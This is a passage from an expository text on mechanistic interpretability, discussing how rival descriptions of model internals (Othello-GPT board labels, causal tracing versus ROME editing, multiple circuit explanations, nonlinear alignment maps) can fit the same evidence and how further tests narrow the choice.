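Researchers who agree that Coconut's probabilities rise after each thought can still disagree about whether to call this a search. Feature labels and circuit descriptions always go beyond the measurements, and most philosophers of interpretability regard explanations as theory-laden. The choice between descriptions is still not arbitrary, because two descriptions may lead researchers to expect different results from the next experiment. But some rival descriptions fit every result, and with some methods, researchers can find support for almost any description they try.

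### Two ways to label an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each player flips any line of the opponent's discs that they trap between two of their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, with no information about the rules or the board. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

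To find out whether the model keeps track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to work out from its activations whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which score each answer with a weighted sum of the activation's entries, got at least 20% of the tiles wrong at every layer, only a little better than the roughly 27–29% they got wrong on an untrained network. Probes with a nonlinear layer got the error down to 1.7%. The researchers concluded that if the model represents the board, it does not do so in a simple linear form.

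Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained weights but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes classified up to 99.6% of the tiles correctly with these labels, compared with about 75% with black and white labels.

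A little arithmetic explains the difference. Let *m* be +1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let *t* be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The colour of the disc, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

*c* = *m* · *t*.

If the activations contain *m* and *t* as separate numbers, a linear probe can recover *m*. But no weighted sum of *m* and *t* separates black discs from white ones, because a disc is black when both numbers are +1 and also when both are −1. A nonlinear probe can combine the two numbers to recover the colour. About 53% of the tiles are empty, so a linear probe that identified every empty tile but classified the colour of the rest at chance would be about 53 + 47/2 = 76.5% accurate. Both groups' linear probes scored close to this on black and white.

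The weights and activations stayed the same, and linear probes for black and white still failed. Nanda and colleagues say that their results do not contradict the earlier ones. Changing the labels used for the probes changed the conclusion about whether the model represents the board linearly.

Interventions on the board did little to decide between the labels. Li and colleagues adjusted activations step by step until their nonlinear probe gave a different board, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on that board. Nanda and colleagues only had to add a vector at each layer to turn "yours" into "mine". The predictions averaged 0.12 errors with the first method and 0.10 with the second, compared with 2.72 without intervention.

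The attention heads gave better evidence. Some attend only to moves by the current player and others only to moves by the opponent, so each head switches between Black's moves and White's every turn. Someone who thinks the model tracks colours would expect a head to keep attending to one colour's moves.

Nanda and colleagues expected the model to work out the board first and the legal moves afterwards, but they found that late in the game it often had the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler circuits can handle many late positions. Believing in a description had not stopped them from finding a result that conflicted with it. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports further evidence, from seven kinds of language model, that models can learn the board.

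### Where tracing locates a fact and where editing changes it

In research on how language models recall facts, describing facts as "stored" led people to expect a connection between two measurements that turned out to be almost unrelated. Kevin Meng and colleagues chose to edit facts in the early-to-middle MLP layers because of their causal tracing experiments, which used noise and restored activations. Their editing method, ROME, changes the weights of one MLP so that the model gives a new answer, for example that a university in Madrid is in Sweden.

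Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether the layer where tracing locates a particular fact is also a good place to edit it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, completes correctly. For each fact and each of several layers, they compared the tracing effect with the success of an edit:

rewrite score = (new answer's probability after the edit − before) / (1 − before).

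The rewrite score is the increase in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible increase, so an edit that raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.90 scores 0.89/0.99, or about 0.90. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effects and rewrite scores was −0.13, and in most layers it was near zero. The edited layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effects raised this to 94.8%.

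ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing effects never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation, even for a goal designed to resemble tracing.

Neither measurement was wrong. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing locates activations that carry information about the fact, while editing shows where a change to the weights can override it. Ines might say that a fact is "stored" in layer 17 because restoring that layer brings the answer back, while Ravi says it is "stored" in layer 6 because editing that layer replaces the answer. They can accept each other's results and, as with caloric, settle most of their disagreement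 by reporting what they did without using the word "stored".

### Listing every explanation of a small network

In the Othello case, researchers had to think of the second description before they could compare the two. For very small networks, they can instead list every explanation of a given kind and count how many pass the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

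They began with the approach of finding a circuit and then interpreting it. They tested every combination of neurons and connections with the rest of the network removed, and found 85 circuits that always gave the right answer. For each neuron in a circuit, they then listed the logic gates consistent with its activations. For example, a neuron's activation might be 0 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if any activation above 0.25 counts as "true", but AND if the cut-off is 0.75. The connections to other neurons rule out some readings, but each circuit still had about 536 interpretations on average, or 45,543 in total.

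They also worked in the other direction, by proposing an algorithm and searching the network for it. They counted 56 formulas for XOR, such as "either but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and tested two of the 56 with interchange interventions, as in distributed alignment search. They found 159 ways to match the formulas' variables to neurons with perfect accuracy, including at least one for each formula.

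As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one interpretation. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer interpretations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

The totals exaggerate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in slightly different groups of neurons. Few people would argue over that. But Méloux and colleagues also found that two different algorithms passed the same interventional test on the same network, and researchers would want a test to settle that kind of dispute.

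Results from larger models are more mixed. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found circuits with different structures that did the same job, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found circuits that were not interchangeable. Which circuit a researcher reports may not matter much if the alternatives do the same job, but if they do different jobs, researchers might be able to decide between them with further experiments.

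### Alignment maps that can fit any algorithm

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result about alignment maps like those that distributed alignment search learns. If the map can be arbitrarily complex, it can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task, with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can, that different inputs always produce different activations, that every layer has some activation leading to each possible output, and that the algorithm's steps can fit the order of the layers.

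The proof works because each activation corresponds to only one input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore compute the value the algorithm's variable should have for that input and put it in the chosen coordinates. After the researcher swaps those coordinates, the map can convert the result into an activation that makes the network give the required answer. Because the map itself then performs the algorithm's computation, the perfect score is no evidence that the network does too.

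The theorem shows only that such a map exists, but Sutter and colleagues also trained some. They used the indirect object task and an algorithm with one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With nonlinear maps, they reached 100% accuracy on untrained language models. They also matched the algorithm to two small trained models that had never learned the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which covers only networks that solve the task.

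One response is to allow only linear maps. In a model with 410 million parameters, these came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's success at the task. But someone who allows only linear maps is assuming that networks represent variables as directions. If they find no linear map that works, they can't tell whether the network uses a different algorithm or represents the variable in another form. They also can't use this method to test whether networks represent things linearly in general.

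One reason to accept this assumption is that every part of a transformer that reads the residual stream starts by taking weighted sums, so later parts can easily use information in linear form. However, Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. In the Othello case, a nonlinear probe can read "black" and "white" almost perfectly, so the probe results favour "mine" and "yours" only for someone who thinks the information a model uses is probably in linear form.

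Linear maps can also mislead researchers. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some link unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one task, a map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations, which are more restricted, failed to find meaningful representations in tasks that needed a more flexible map.

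### What can narrow the choice

Researchers could prefer the simplest description that passes, but in experiments by Méloux and colleagues, more than one description still remained. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that an explanation should be rejected because it uses one more neuron than a completely different one. What counts as simple can also depend on a person's vocabulary. Nanda and colleagues imagine a model that calculates gravity and contains a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law uses.

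Testing descriptions on new inputs is more effective. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low. A real variable for word order should work with any name, whereas a map that has learned what to do with particular names is of little use for others. Philosophers discussed a similar problem well before neural networks became common. According to "triviality arguments", almost any physical system would count as running almost any program unless there are strict limits on the mapping. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) that such questions are most usefully approached through generalisation and prediction.

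*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends further interventions for networks in which several mechanisms can each produce the same behaviour. If two pathways can each supply the right answer alone, a circuit containing only the first and a circuit containing only the second both pass the usual test and are equally simple. But disabling each pathway separately and then both together shows that the model fails only when it loses both, so neither circuit is the whole explanation.

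Interventions can even distinguish networks that behave identically. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) studied 30 recurrent networks, all perfectly accurate at tracking whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. Replacing two units was enough to transfer this information from one run to another in ten of the networks, but nineteen needed three and one needed four. (The threshold was success in more than 90% of cases.)

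Some rival descriptions survive all these tests because one is a translation of the other. Geiger and colleagues give an example with four inputs that are each 0 or 1. In one description, the system computes

*B*₁ is 1 if the first two inputs match, *B*₂ is 1 if the last two match, and *C* is 1 if *B*₁ = *B*₂.

In the other, it computes

*D*₁ = 1 if the first two inputs match, *D*₂ = the final answer, worked out from all four inputs, and *C* = *D*₂.

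Anyone who knows the values in one description can calculate them in the other, since *B*₂ is 1 exactly when *D*₁ = *D*₂.

Once researchers specify exactly which physical values an intervention overwrites, both descriptions predict the same answer. Suppose the first pair match and the second do not, so *B*₁ = 1, *B*₂ = 0, *D*₁ = 1, *D*₂ = 0 and the answer is 0. Changing only *B*₁ to 0 changes the answer to 1, while changing only *D*₁ to 0 leaves it at 0. These results don't conflict, because changing *D*₁ alone means changing both *B*₁ and *B*₂. The descriptions can then differ only in which change counts as altering a single thing.

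Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between "black and white" and "mine and yours". The alternating attention heads are evidence that the model's parts handle "mine" and "yours" separately, but this matters only to people who regard heads as meaningful parts. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists accept a similar situation in classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

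In most disputes that matter for safety, the competing descriptions probably predict different measurements. For example, a developer who labels a direction "intent to deceive" and an auditor who thinks it represents role-play should expect different activations when a model plays a character without misleading anyone, and they can test that.

### Assumptions behind causal claims

People can look for such a test only if they know what a description assumes. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined whether papers state the assumptions under which their evidence would support one causal explanation over others. For activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch does not activate a pathway the model normally leaves unused, like those Liu and Chen planted. None of the ten papers Lin and Liu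 audited had a section on these assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately stating what the claim assumed.

Lin and Liu chose the ten papers themselves and one person coded them, so the results do not show how common the problem is. They extended the audit to 30 papers and again found no sections on assumptions. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue and year, so they could have missed a section that the abstract didn't mention. The two coders also often disagreed about whether an abstract partly disclosed the paper's assumptions.

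*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of claims with the evidence for them. It uses three levels of causal question from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and illustrates them with a model that refuses harmful requests.

| Level | Question about refusal | What an answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations occur when the model refuses? | People can predict refusal from this layer |
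| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often it refuses? | Changes here affect refusal on the tested prompts |
| Counterfactual | For a harmful request that it answered, what change would have made it refuse? | That change would have worked in that case |

Joshi and colleagues studied 186 claims from 50 papers and found that readers could interpret about half of them as stronger than the evidence supports. For example, an author who has used a probe may write that a layer "encodes" a concept, and some readers will take this to mean that the model uses the concept. Joshi and colleagues add that authors may be following the conventions of their field, so that figure is not an estimate of how many findings are wrong.

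They consider the counterfactual level especially hard to reach. It is easier for networks than for people in one respect, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and see whether the model refuses. It is harder to show that a change that would have worked identifies the refusal mechanism, because the researcher has to rule out other mechanisms that could have produced the same result, which no single run can do.

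### How descriptions influence what researchers measure

Researchers also use descriptions to decide what to measure. Li and colleagues trained their probes on black and white, the colours people see on the board. When the linear probes failed, they developed a nonlinear method for changing the board. Nanda and colleagues used a different description, so they trained different probes and could intervene by adding vectors. They warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model.

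Similarly, earlier work on factual recall had described MLP layers as important, and Hase and colleagues cite this as their reason for tracing only MLP layers. A researcher who thought attention heads were mainly responsible for recall would have traced those and collected different numbers. The description can also affect which prompts and scores a researcher chooses. Someone who thinks head 10.7 suppresses repetition will probably write prompts with repeated words and measure the logits of those words, and may never try the prompts on which Ines expects the head to reduce confidence.

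The influence of descriptions here is much closer to that of attention, which Fodor allowed for. Because Li and colleagues had published their weights, Nanda and colleagues could look where Li's team had looked, and elsewhere too. The influence Fodor denied would require people with different beliefs to get different numbers from the same protocol. That didn't happen here, since linear probes for black and white still did badly for Nanda and colleagues, who thought in terms of "mine" and "yours".

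The comparison with attention works less well for instruments that researchers train. Choosing where to look does not determine what you find there, but a flexible alignment map can produce whatever result its user hopes for. If Ines and Ravi each propose an algorithm and train such a map, they may both get perfect accuracy on the same network. A researcher who relies on such a map faces much the same danger as Fodor's animal that perceives only what it expects, even though no belief has altered a measurement. Unlike the animal, Ines can check for this by training the same kind of map on Ravi's algorithm, or on a network with random weights. If the accuracy is still perfect, she knows that her own result was no evidence for her theory.
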